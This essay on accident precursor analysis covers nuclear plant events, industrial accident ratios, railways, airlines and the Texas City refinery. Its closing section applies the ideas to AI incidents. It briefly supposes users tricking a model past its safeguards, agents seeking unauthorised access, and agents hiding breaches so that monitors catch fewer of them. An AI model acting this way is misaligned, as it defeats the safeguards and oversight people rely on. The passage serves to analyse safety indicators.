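Suppose a storm had cut the grid power during those 90 days and the second generator had started normally. The conditional probability would be 0.05 × 0.10, or 5 × 10⁻³. The event would be a significant precursor, with a score more than 140 times as high, although the plant had neglected its generator in the same way. Anyone judging the plant's maintenance should treat the two cases alike, because the plant had no control over the storm. The higher score still correctly measures how close the plant came to an accident.

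A short overlap between two faults can add more risk than a long single fault. If the crew had taken the second generator out of service for five of the 90 days, the increase would have been about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. Those five days would have added more risk than the other 85 combined, so the analysts search for overlaps.

The score also depends on whether the generators fail independently. If the first failed because of a maintenance mistake, the same mechanics may have made the same mistake on the second. Raising the second generator's chance of failure from 5% to 25% would bring the increase to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, enough to count as an important precursor. The 10% chance that recovery fails is probably the least certain figure, because it is a guess about how people would perform in an emergency. If the true figure were 30%, the score would triple.

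Real faults of this kind have scored lower. The NRC gave a score of 3 × 10⁻⁶ to a 73-day generator fault at the North Anna plant in Virginia. A generator failure at Sequoyah in Tennessee in 2023 scored 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other. Real plants usually have other ways to cool the fuel, such as steam-driven pumps, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Why a count of precursors misleads

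Plants issued 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and the analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth, a failed generator at Waterford, had no event report and came from an inspection finding. Two of the ten precursors came from one faulty part in a backup generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, because it affected both reactors and the NRC counts each reactor separately.

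From 2015 to 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. Their average risk was about 67 times that of the other 72. A plant or an industry could therefore halve its number of precursors and still become more dangerous.

The count also depends on where the NRC sets the threshold. For 1987 the analysts found 63 precursors, but that year they began to separate out those that scored below 10⁻⁶, which left 33 in the main list. Someone comparing that list with earlier ones might think safety had improved greatly.

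Sattison warns against using the programme's reports to work out overall trends in risk, because the NRC has changed its selection criteria and models so often. The NRC is less cautious and concludes from the fall in precursors between 1969 and 2023 that safety appears to have improved significantly, though it says these data should be only one input to such a judgement. It also says its early counts are probably too low, because the screening of the 1970s and 1980s usually dropped failures that left a backup in place. If so, the fall in the number of precursors was steeper than the counts show. The fall in risk is harder to judge, because the simpler calculations analysts used until 1992 may have overstated the risk of some early events.

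Adding up the scores is better than counting events, but the total can swing widely when it depends on one or two events. The NRC found no significant trend in the total risk or the overall rate of precursors between 2015 and 2024. It takes the lack of a significant rise as a sign that the plants' risk management and its own oversight remain effective. This is fairly weak evidence, because with only about seven precursors a year, a statistical test could easily miss a moderate rise. Backup generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, matching the programme's three-year record, but even that was not a statistically significant trend.

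### Events that the models do not cover

An analyst can score an event only if the model includes the path from that event to core damage. In 1990 the NRC listed 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that it did not score because it lacked information or could not practically analyse them. By 1997 there were no events in this second category, probably in part because the models had improved.

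The plant models did not all include earthquakes until the end of 2017, or high winds until 2020. Most still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately, often without an exact figure. An event might therefore score higher today than an identical one did ten years ago, only because the model now includes more ways for it to end badly.

The highest-scoring event on the NRC's list of significant precursors is a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the seal around some cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and its crew had to cool it by other means. The programme later put the chance of core damage at 0.4. Anyone modelling the plant beforehand probably would not have included the candle, although they could have included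 a cable fire.

### The valve that stuck at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut the flow of water to one of the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. A relief valve opened and closed nine times to release pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The fuel was not damaged. The programme later gave the event a score of 10⁻³, just enough to count as a significant precursor.

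Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The crew thought it had closed. They also misread how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and the fuel overheated and melted.

The committee that recommended analysing precursors reported a year after the Davis-Besse event and six months before Three Mile Island. If the programme had existed in 1977, an analyst would have had to list what had to go right to keep a stuck relief valve from leading to core damage. The crew had to notice the leak and close a second valve to stop it. Until they did, the emergency pumps had to replace the lost water, and the crew had to leave them running. Most of this depended on people reading their instruments correctly, so the analyst would have had reason to ask how often a crew would misread them. Publishing the answer could have warned other plants,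 much as a national reporting system might have warned other airlines about the approach to Dulles.

The score alone would probably not have drawn much attention to the valve. The NRC's list has 36 significant precursors from before the Three Mile Island accident, and 29 of them scored higher than this one. An event at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978 scored 0.3, 300 times as high. Davis-Besse had two more significant precursors within three months of the stuck valve, so a regulator reading the list might well have worried more about the plant than the valve.

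Hindsight may also have affected the score. The analysts calculated it after Three Mile Island, when they knew that a crew could misunderstand a stuck relief valve for hours. An analyst in 1977 might have assumed that almost any crew would spot the leak, and calculated a much lower score. The description of the path to core damage would have been more useful than the score if someone at the other plants had read it.

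In February 1980, eleven months after Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Crystal River in Florida when an electrical fault cut power to many of the instruments, leaving about 70% of that group dead or inaccurate. The operator decided there was too little information to justify turning off the emergency pumps and left them running. About 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building, but the core was not damaged. The event scored 5 × 10⁻³, five times the score of the event at Davis-Besse.

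## Two nuclear safety claims tested against precursor records

Once analysts could score single events, they could add up the scores and compare the total with the industry's claims about its own risk. The first such comparison, in 1982, tested a claim about every commercial reactor in the United States. In 2002, an event at Davis-Besse tested what one company had told the NRC.

### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

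The first claim comes from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated the chance of a core melt at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 20,000.

By the end of 1979, US reactors had run for 432 reactor-years. If the 1975 figure was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%, yet the Three Mile Island accident had happened. But one accident gives only a rough estimate of the rate. A true rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year would have a 5% chance of producing at least one accident in that time, and a rate about 90 times higher, 1.1 × 10⁻², would have a 5% chance of producing at most one.

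Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, tried to narrow the range by using events that had stopped short of severe core damage. They worked for Science Applications, a contractor to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports. They took the precursors in which something had actually disrupted a plant, such as a loss of grid power, added up the conditional probabilities of core damage, and divided by 432 reactor-years. They also added an allowance for losses of main feedwater, which plants did not have to report. They estimated between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ severe core damage accidents per reactor-year, or 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure for core melt.

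Three events supplied most of this. Robert Minogue, who ran the NRC's research office, gave the breakdown in a memo on the dispute that followed (Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*). Three Mile Island scored 1 because its core was actually damaged, and it accounted for about half of the upper estimate. The Browns Ferry fire scored 0.39 and added a fifth. At Rancho Seco, a light bulb dropped into a control panel cut power to many of the instruments. That event scored 0.25 and added an eighth. All the other events made up the remaining sixth. Without the top three, the estimate would have been in the high 10⁻⁴s, still more than ten times the 1975 figure.

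The comparison was between slightly different events, because a core can suffer severe damage without melting. Duke Power, a utility, told the NRC that severe damage is about ten times as likely as melting. If so, the gap shrinks to a factor of between three and nine, and the chance of at least one severe core damage accident in 432 reactor-years rises from 2% to 19%. Three Mile Island would then have been unlucky but not very surprising. This defence seemed stronger in 1982 than it was, because engineers had not yet discovered how much of the fuel at Three Mile Island had melted.

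Minarick explained the method to the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting in July 1982, and the transcript, the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982), shows how little data some of the numbers rested on. One example is auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply of water to the steam generators, for which he had found eight failures in eleven years. He counted a failure as 1 if nobody could have fixed it within about 20 minutes, 0.5 if somebody could have fixed it at the equipment, and 0.1 if an operator could have fixed it easily from the control room, which gave a total of 6.1. He divided this by about 5,600 occasions on which plants had tested or needed the system, and got a failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³. The 5,600 was an estimate, because plants report failures and not successful starts. He had also rechecked a random tenth of the reports, and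 concluded that the screening had probably caught about 83% of the precursors.

Even so, many of the failure rates were within a factor of ten of those in the 1975 study. One difference was that small leaks of cooling water turned out to be about ten times as common. Minogue thought the two approaches disagreed about the total mainly because of failures with a shared cause and subtle interactions between systems, which the risk models of the time could not represent. The fire at Browns Ferry, which disabled several cooling systems at once, is an example.

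### The industry's factor of thirty

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities had set up after Three Mile Island, published a reply in September 1982 concluding that the estimate was thirty times too high. Its reviewers argued that the event trees left out equipment that could have helped, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that the authors gave operators too little credit for improvising. The reviewers also allowed for the expected effect of repairs and new procedures that plants had adopted since the accidents.

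The Browns Ferry fire shows how far apart reasonable-looking judgements can end up. The crew could cool the core with high-pressure pumps, or else lower the pressure and use low-pressure pumps. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497 "Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents"*, set out the numbers that each side used. The 1982 study gave the high-pressure pumps no chance of working, gave the crew a 25% chance of failing to lower the pressure, and gave the low-pressure pumps a 10% chance of failing:

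1 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10) ≈ 0.33

Later parts of the event tree brought this to 0.39. INPO used 5%, 6% and 1% for the same three failures:

0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0035

None of INPO's three changes looks outrageous on its own, except perhaps the first, but together they cut the score about a hundredfold. Basin and colleagues found that INPO's probabilities were lower than the study's for all but one of the events INPO's reviewers recalculated, and attributed this to a systematic difference between two groups of experts. Basin and colleagues worked for the same firm as Minarick and Kukielka, so they were not neutral.

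INPO's reviewers also changed the denominator from 432 reactor-years to about 1,500 by counting reactors in other countries and time after 1979. Extra reactor-years help in estimating a rate only if someone also searches them for events. Minogue pointed out that INPO had not searched the added years for precursors.

He also rejected the factor of thirty. It seemed to come from leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the summed scores of all the other significant precursors, including those in which nothing had disrupted the plant's operation. When he compared the two sides on the same basis, he found a factor of only four to seven.

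| | 1982 study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Severe core damage per reactor-year, all events | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

INPO's 0.27 for Three Mile Island reflects the longer period, since one accident in 1,500 reactor-years equals roughly 0.3 of an accident in 432. This entry affects the total more than all the others. If INPO had counted Three Mile Island as one accident in 432 reactor-years and kept its other figures, its estimate would have been about 2.4 × 10⁻³, well inside the range it was disputing. Its arguments about pumps and operators therefore made little difference to the total. Even with the extra years, INPO's figure was 15 times the 1975 estimate for core melt.

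Some corrections were clearly right. The ninth-ranked event in the 1982 study was a loss of grid power at the small La Crosse plant in Wisconsin. The owner showed that the analysts had misunderstood the plant's cooling systems, and Oak Ridge agreed that the score should fall from 1.8 × 10⁻² to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. After considering the reviews, the contractors revised their overall estimate to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³.

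### Why adding up the scores overstates the risk

A better objection than any of INPO's was that treating a barrier that worked as if it might have failed is sensible when scoring one event, but inflates the total when the scores are added together.

Suppose that plants lose grid power 1,000 times. The backup generator fails on 50 of those occasions, and on five of the 50 the crew cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. There are five accidents, and an ideal estimator would return five. The sum of the scores is much higher:

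- In 950 cases the generator worked. Each scores 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, which makes 4.75 in total.
- In 45 cases the generator failed but the crew restored power. Each scores 0.10, which makes 4.5.
- In five cases the core was damaged. Each scores 1, which makes 5.

The total is 14.25, nearly three times the true number. It adds the scores of the first two groups, which are estimates of how many accidents to expect, to the number of actual accidents.

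Minarick told the commissioners that his method had this bias and guessed that it was about a factor of three. Correcting for it gave the lower figure of 1.7 × 10⁻³. The published range was therefore one estimate with and without a rough correction for overcounting, not a margin of statistical error. Another NRC office thought the overcounting could be considerably worse.

One remedy is to use the events only to estimate how often each failure occurs, and then multiply those rates. In the example, the generator fails 50 times in 1,000 and the crew fails five times in 50, so 1,000 losses of power should produce 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10, or five accidents. The NRC's research office tried this for pressurised water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island. It got 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year with the 1982 study's failure rates and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with INPO's. But multiplying separate rates ignores which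 failures actually occurred together, so the result will be too low if failures tend to coincide.

Statisticians later proposed several other estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the plain sum with three of them on precursors from 1990 to 1993. The comparison can show how far the methods differ, but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true frequency for those years. Any claim about their bias has to come from theory, as in the example above.

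The NRC kept using the yearly sum as a "convenient indicator" of how safely the plants had run as a group, but warned that many small contributions can produce the same sum as one or two large ones.

### What the NRC trusted the precursors to show

Minogue considered precursor analysis most reliable for finding the events that came closest to severe core damage, less reliable for finding paths to an accident that the risk models had missed or handled poorly, and least reliable for estimating the frequency of accidents. He reasoned that each step from the observed event towards core damage replaces observation with calculation, and estimating the frequency of core damage requires all of those steps.

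He called the 52 highest-scoring events a "reasonably defensible set" of the most important ones, whatever their exact probabilities. This seems fair for the set, but less so for the order. In the comparison by Basin and colleagues, only four of the study's top ten are also in INPO's top ten. Rancho Seco drops from third to sixteenth, and INPO's reviewers considered about a quarter of the 52 events not significant. The two sides agreed about the extremes, Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry, but those events were obviously serious without any calculation.

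The second use produced a more original finding. Minogue thought Rancho Seco arguably belonged to a class of accident that no risk model had covered, in which the reactor vessel cools too fast while still under high pressure and may crack. The NRC was already researching this danger. Minogue's point about the gap in the models does not depend on whether the event's score was 0.25 or 0.00036.

Minogue compared the accident frequency estimated from precursors with the published risk calculations for individual plants, which averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. He considered the two consistent if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, on the assumption that plants had fixed the causes. Leaving them out is reasonable for predicting future accidents, provided the fixes worked. It is much too lenient as a test of what the industry had believed in 1975, because no record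 could ever contradict a model if accidents were dropped once their causes had been fixed.

According to its preface, the 1982 study's estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. That range includes the 1975 figure. The 1975 figure was probably too optimistic for the plants of the 1970s, since every calculation that kept the three big events came out at least 15 times higher, though the difference between core damage and core melt might explain a factor of ten. But the precursors could not provide a firm estimate to replace it.

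They also did not show that the claim had no basis. WASH-1400 laid out its reasoning publicly, and outsiders could check it. Its weak point was overconfidence, and in 1978 the committee that recommended precursor analysis also judged the study's stated margins of error far too narrow. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island.

### Later estimates came closer to the models

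The provisional estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, roughly a tenth of the earlier one. Most of the fall came from the absence of another Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry or Rancho Seco in two years, which is weak evidence of improvement. Over a longer period the case is stronger. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, estimated from US precursors that the frequency of core damage fell by two orders of magnitude after 1979. They concluded that the recent record supports the industry's own figures of less than 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. (One of the four works at a Swiss nuclear plant.)

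This agreement is less independent than it sounds, because any path to core damage that the plant models omit will be missing from both sides of the comparison. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the US precursors between 2000 and 2010. They also acknowledge that their method may miss the rarest accidents, those more severe than anything a plant was designed for. In *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022) built simplified models to judge different plants by the same standard. They found good agreement with detailed models, but that too is agreement between models. In 2004, the NRC described precursor analysis as a "partial check" on the main accident scenarios in its risk models, which seems about right.

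Real accidents provide a cruder check that does not depend on the models. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident, because a single tsunami caused them all, the total is three accidents. The chance of three or more in that time is about 19% at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and about one in 2,000 at 10⁻⁵. A worldwide average of 10⁻⁴ is therefore much more believable than 10⁻⁵, though a particular plant could still be far better or worse than the average.

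### What Davis-Besse's operator told the NRC

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the precursor programme's main purpose was to evaluate the risk from all plants together. It was not designed to judge particular plants, and the question at Davis-Besse was whether one operator's account of its own reactor was true.

In a pressurised water reactor, the control rods enter through nozzles in the steel head that closes the top of the reactor vessel. In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of these nozzles. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out and leave a hole in the vessel. In August the NRC asked operators how they had inspected their nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year or justify waiting.

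Davis-Besse was one of the vulnerable plants. Its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling in the spring. That autumn it argued, in letters and meetings, that its inspections at earlier shutdowns made it safe to keep running. It did not make clear how poor those inspections had been. Boric acid deposits, left behind when cooling water leaked and evaporated, had covered so much of the head that workers could not see many of the nozzles. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002.

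In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel. Only the vessel's stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held in the cooling water, at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later scored the event at 6 × 10⁻³, or about one chance in 170 of core damage, which is six times the threshold for a significant precursor. The score also accounted for faults that investigators had found in the plant's emergency cooling.

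Until then the NRC had rated the plant green, the best of its four colours, and had given it only routine inspections. The ratings used measures such as unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety equipment and the leakage rate, which had stayed within the legal limit. None measured the condition of the head. In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the company had influenced the decision to let the plant keep running.

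The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million in 2005. In January 2006 the company admitted, in an agreement with the Department of Justice, that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while trying to persuade it that the plant could run safely past the end of 2001. The company agreed to pay $28 million, and prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges. Juries later convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor.

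Davis-Besse accounted for a disproportionate share of the older precursors. It started up in August 1977, so by the end of 1979 it had contributed about half of one per cent of the 432 reactor-years. Yet the tables in Minogue's memo attribute four of the 52 highest-scoring events of 1969 to 1979 to the plant, and two of the eight for 1980 and 1981. By 2001, however, these events were weak grounds for doubting a letter about nozzles, because they mostly concerned pumps and electrical supplies, and a plant can change its equipment, staff and managers in twenty years.

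The score of 6 × 10⁻³ does not show that the company misled anyone either. If the acid had corroded the same cavity in a place that nobody could have inspected, the score would have been just as high, but the company's statements might have been honest. The evidence against the statements was in the plant's own files, including work records and videos of the earlier inspections, which showed that the company was relying on inspections that could not support its assurances. Anyone who had compared the letters with the videos in the autumn of 2001, months before workers found the hole, could have known this without a risk model.

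## When a lesser event says something about a catastrophe

The early precursors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant gave little warning of its corroding reactor head because they mostly involved other equipment. Anyone who treats lesser events as evidence about a catastrophe assumes that they share causes. Safety specialists have argued about this assumption since 1931.

### Heinrich's triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich estimated from insurance claims that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top. Heinrich wanted employers to investigate the other 329 accidents too, instead of concentrating on the disabling one.

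Other researchers found different ratios. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found that for every serious injury there were ten minor injuries, 30 incidents with property damage and 600 with no visible damage. A German study put the ratio at 70,000 near accidents for each death. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, reviews this history and notes that the ratios are incompatible, as one would expect from different kinds of work. She adds that nobody had established whether any of them stays the same from year to year.

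Removing accidents at the bottom of the triangle need not remove a proportionate number at the top, even if the ratio is correct, though many managers have taken the triangle to mean that it will. Suppose a factory has 290 slips and 10 electric shocks a year, and that one in 10,000 slips and one in 20 shocks is fatal. The factory should expect about 0.53 deaths a year, nearly all from shocks. Halving the number of slips would reduce total accidents by 48% but expected deaths by less than 3%. Halving the number of shocks would hardly change the total but would reduce expected deaths by 47%.

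### The common-cause hypothesis

Heinrich also claimed that near misses, minor accidents and major accidents have the same causes, which is now known as the common-cause hypothesis. Wright stresses that the ratios neither support nor refute this hypothesis. They show how often accidents of each severity happen, not why they happen.

Heinrich's evidence was a chart of 50,000 accidents, in which the mix of causes was much the same at all three levels of severity. He allowed only one cause per accident, seems to have assigned them all himself, and left the chart out of every later edition. The 1980 edition, with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors, rejects the hypothesis. It reports that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of the most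 serious cases. A safety manager who ranked hazards by the number of minor injuries would put electricity near the bottom.

Heinrich distinguished in 1931 between what injures people and the reason for the accident. Electricity injures people, but the reason for the accident might be haste or poor training, which could equally make someone drop a crate. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis less useful. Haste is common in both offices and substations, but it electrocutes people only where there are live cables. A shared cause is therefore little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe unless one also knows what that cause could lead to in a given setting.

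### A test on British railways

Wright tested the hypothesis on one British train company and published the results with Tjerk van der Schaaf in 2004. She collected 240 incidents, of which 17 caused deaths or injuries, 25 caused only damage and 198 were near misses. Many of the near misses involved a train passing a red signal. She identified 750 causes, sorted them into 21 types, such as inattention, fatigue, maintenance and equipment design, and compared each type's share of the causes at each level of severity.

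Only three of the 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between injury incidents and near misses, and all three were more common in injury incidents. Poor procedures made up 16.6% of the causes of injury incidents and 6.9% of the causes of near misses. The figures were 10.2% and 2.3% for mistakes from misunderstanding the situation, and 7.7% and 0.7% for poor training. Wright calls this "qualified support" for the hypothesis.

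The score of 18 out of 21 overstates the support. With only 17 injury incidents, the test could easily have missed moderate differences in the other types. The three differences it did find may not be real, because the injury incidents and near misses were mostly investigated in different ways. All 17 injury incidents had gone through a formal inquiry, with witnesses and a panel, but only 11 of the 198 near misses had. Most of the other near misses came from short reports by drivers' managers or from confidential interviews with drivers. Wright suggests that managers tend to look for failures of training and procedure, while a driver who misunderstood a situation may never realize it.

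If the differences are real, they matter a great deal, because a company that relied on its near misses would have concluded that training was almost irrelevant, although it accounted for one in thirteen of the causes when people got hurt.

Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, repeated the test on Dutch trains that had passed red signals and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. This result is easier to believe than a general law about accidents because all the events began the same way, and a train that passes a red signal but stops short of another train has already gone through most of the steps that lead to a collision.

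### Do airlines with more incidents kill more passengers?

In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang asked whether airlines with more non-fatal incidents are more dangerous to fly with. They measured danger as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. They added up the proportion of passengers killed in each accident and divided the sum by the number of flights. An accident that killed a fifth of those on board added 0.2 to the sum.

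For large US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996, they found these correlations with passenger death risk:

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death risks, and the correlation became more negative as the events became more serious. If non-fatal events were a good guide to danger, the correlation would be positive and would grow stronger with severity. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled, while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level.

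These results do not show that serious accidents make an airline safer. Even with ten airlines, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 in either direction before chance became an unlikely explanation. The doubling may also reflect better reporting. More fundamentally, the death risks were themselves largely a matter of luck. For 1987 to 1996, Barnett and Wang found no statistically significant difference between the seven largest established airlines. USAir's death risk was five times that of the others in that decade, but had been about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the airlines were in fact about equally safe, there was no real difference in safety for even a perfect indicator to detect.

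The result is still a reason not to rank airlines by their incident totals, because nobody has shown that the ranking means anything. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a single incident. Barnett and Wang themselves say that safety professionals must learn what they can from every event. The United crew's descent towards Dulles in October 1974 would have added one to an incident total that was useless as a forecast, but it also showed exactly how a crew could fly into Mount Weather.

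### The injury rate at Texas City

The most harmful confusion of two kinds of event may have been at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them in or near office trailers parked close by, and injured 180.

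Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told BP's head of refining and marketing that their injury rate was the "best ever". That rate mostly reflects *personal safety* hazards, such as falls, burns and dropped tools. The refinery was getting worse at *process safety*, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that the number of times a substance escaped from pipes or tanks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the actions required by its process-safety investigations.

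According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's refining leadership considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injuries had fallen. The federal workplace regulator also relied largely on injury rates to choose which plants to inspect.

Better information was available. In November 2004 managers had shown supervisors a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The site's 2005 business plan included a warning that someone would probably die at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. The tower had also had problems during earlier start-ups, which the Board describes in an appendix along with earlier incidents involving the refinery's vent systems. A high liquid level during an earlier start-up was more informative than a sprained ankle because a high liquid level was one of the steps that led to the explosion.

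At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its US refineries. The panel found that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. It also warned that a long period without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and may make people complacent (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

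The industry then developed indicators for process safety alone. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published a standard with four tiers. The top two count releases of hazardous material, divided by severity. The third counts challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening or a process going outside its safe limits. The fourth tracks whether a site does its maintenance, training and other safety work on time. An overfilled tower would count in the third tier even if nothing escaped, while a worker's fall on the stairs would not count in any tier.

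Insurance Journal (2012) reports that the Board found the same attention to injury rates at BP and its drilling contractor before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) describes a wider pattern in which large fatal accidents sometimes surprise industries whose injury counts have levelled off.

Even a count of process-safety events can include unrelated problems. Many of the 607 releases in 2004 probably had nothing to do with towers, alarms or vent stacks. The rise was a good reason to worry about the refinery's condition, but nobody could have predicted from it which unit would explode.

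### Naming the path first

The railway and refinery cases suggest that **an event is a precursor only if it defeats a barrier on a specified path to the catastrophe.** To apply this rule, an analyst names the catastrophe, writes down the steps that would lead to it, and lists the barriers between them. The analyst then identifies which barriers the event defeated and which were left.

The nearest published idea is Andrew Hale's proposal, which Wright describes, to replace the single triangle with a separate one for each type of accident. A chemical leak would then belong under chemical disasters, and a fall under falls. Hale had found that at one Dutch chemical plant, almost all the injuries that kept people off work happened while they were walking around, using stairs or doing other things unrelated to the chemical process. Counting those injuries could not have shown how well the plant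 contained its chemicals.

The path from a lesser event to a catastrophe has to be written down before the event happens, because afterwards almost anyone can imagine one. When British train drivers and other staff rated the incidents they had reported confidentially, they thought a third could have killed someone. Wright suspects that some exaggerated to get attention and others imagined everything going wrong at once.

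Whether an event is a precursor depends on which barriers failed, not on how close it came to causing harm. Suppose a driver passes a red signal at a place where the track layout makes a collision impossible. The railway records no potential for harm, but the driver's attention, which is also a barrier at busy junctions, has failed. The event is a precursor if the cause, such as a badly placed signal or a tiring shift, could also arise at a busy junction.

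A strict list of known paths would miss some surprises. At Rancho Seco, a dropped light bulb exposed a kind of accident that the reactor risk models had left out. An analyst who finds such an event should add the new path to the list and search the old records again.

### Five kinds of AI event

The table separates five types of bad outcome that people often group together as "AI incidents". *Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. An *agent* is an AI system that acts on a computer or in the world, for example by running code or sending messages.

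| Event | Path it bears on | Paths on which it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chatbot advice | Many people come to harm by following the same bad advice | Deliberate attacks; theft of the model; agents beyond human control |
| Misuse that passes safeguards | An attacker uses the developer's own service to prepare a mass-casualty attack | Theft of the model; agents that act against everyone's wishes |
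| Theft of model weights | An attacker runs a copy without the developer's safeguards or monitoring | Whether those safeguards work on the developer's service; whether the model would act on its own |
| An agent exceeding its authority | An agent gains access that nobody granted, and people cannot stop it in time | Misuse by people; theft by outsiders; whether the agent would also hide what it did |
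| Concealment from the developer | Dangerous behaviour continues because the people responsible do not know about it | Misuse and theft by people; whether the hidden behaviour could cause great harm |

A developer that halves the rate at which its models give harmful advice has prevented real harm. But if it offered the lower rate as evidence that its agents were under control, it would be repeating BP's mistake of treating a falling rate of injuries, such as sprained ankles, as evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

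The value of a misuse incident as evidence about catastrophe depends on which safeguards the user got past. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs a separate program that blocks answers about biological weapons. A user who tricks the model into writing insults has defeated part of the first safeguard but has not tested the second. If the same trick also produces weapon instructions that the program fails to block, both safeguards have failed, and the only remaining obstacle is the practical difficulty of making the weapon.

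An agent can exceed its authority in more than one way. If an engineer gave it a password by mistake, the event shows that the developer's control of permissions is weak. If the agent searched for a password it wasn't permitted to use, the event also shows that the model's training did not restrain it. Both cases might be logged as "unauthorised access", so the record needs to describe what the agent did.

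Concealment affects how to interpret every other type of agent event. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of open breaches but only 10% of hidden ones. If agents commit 100 breaches a month, all in the open, the log will contain 90. If they begin to hide half of them, it will contain 50 (45 open and 5 hidden). A manager might welcome the drop, although agents are still committing 100 breaches a month.

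### Risk models for AI

Nuclear analysts can calculate a score because they have a model of each reactor, with failure rates from decades of operation. No comparable model exists for AI yet, though researchers have started working on one.

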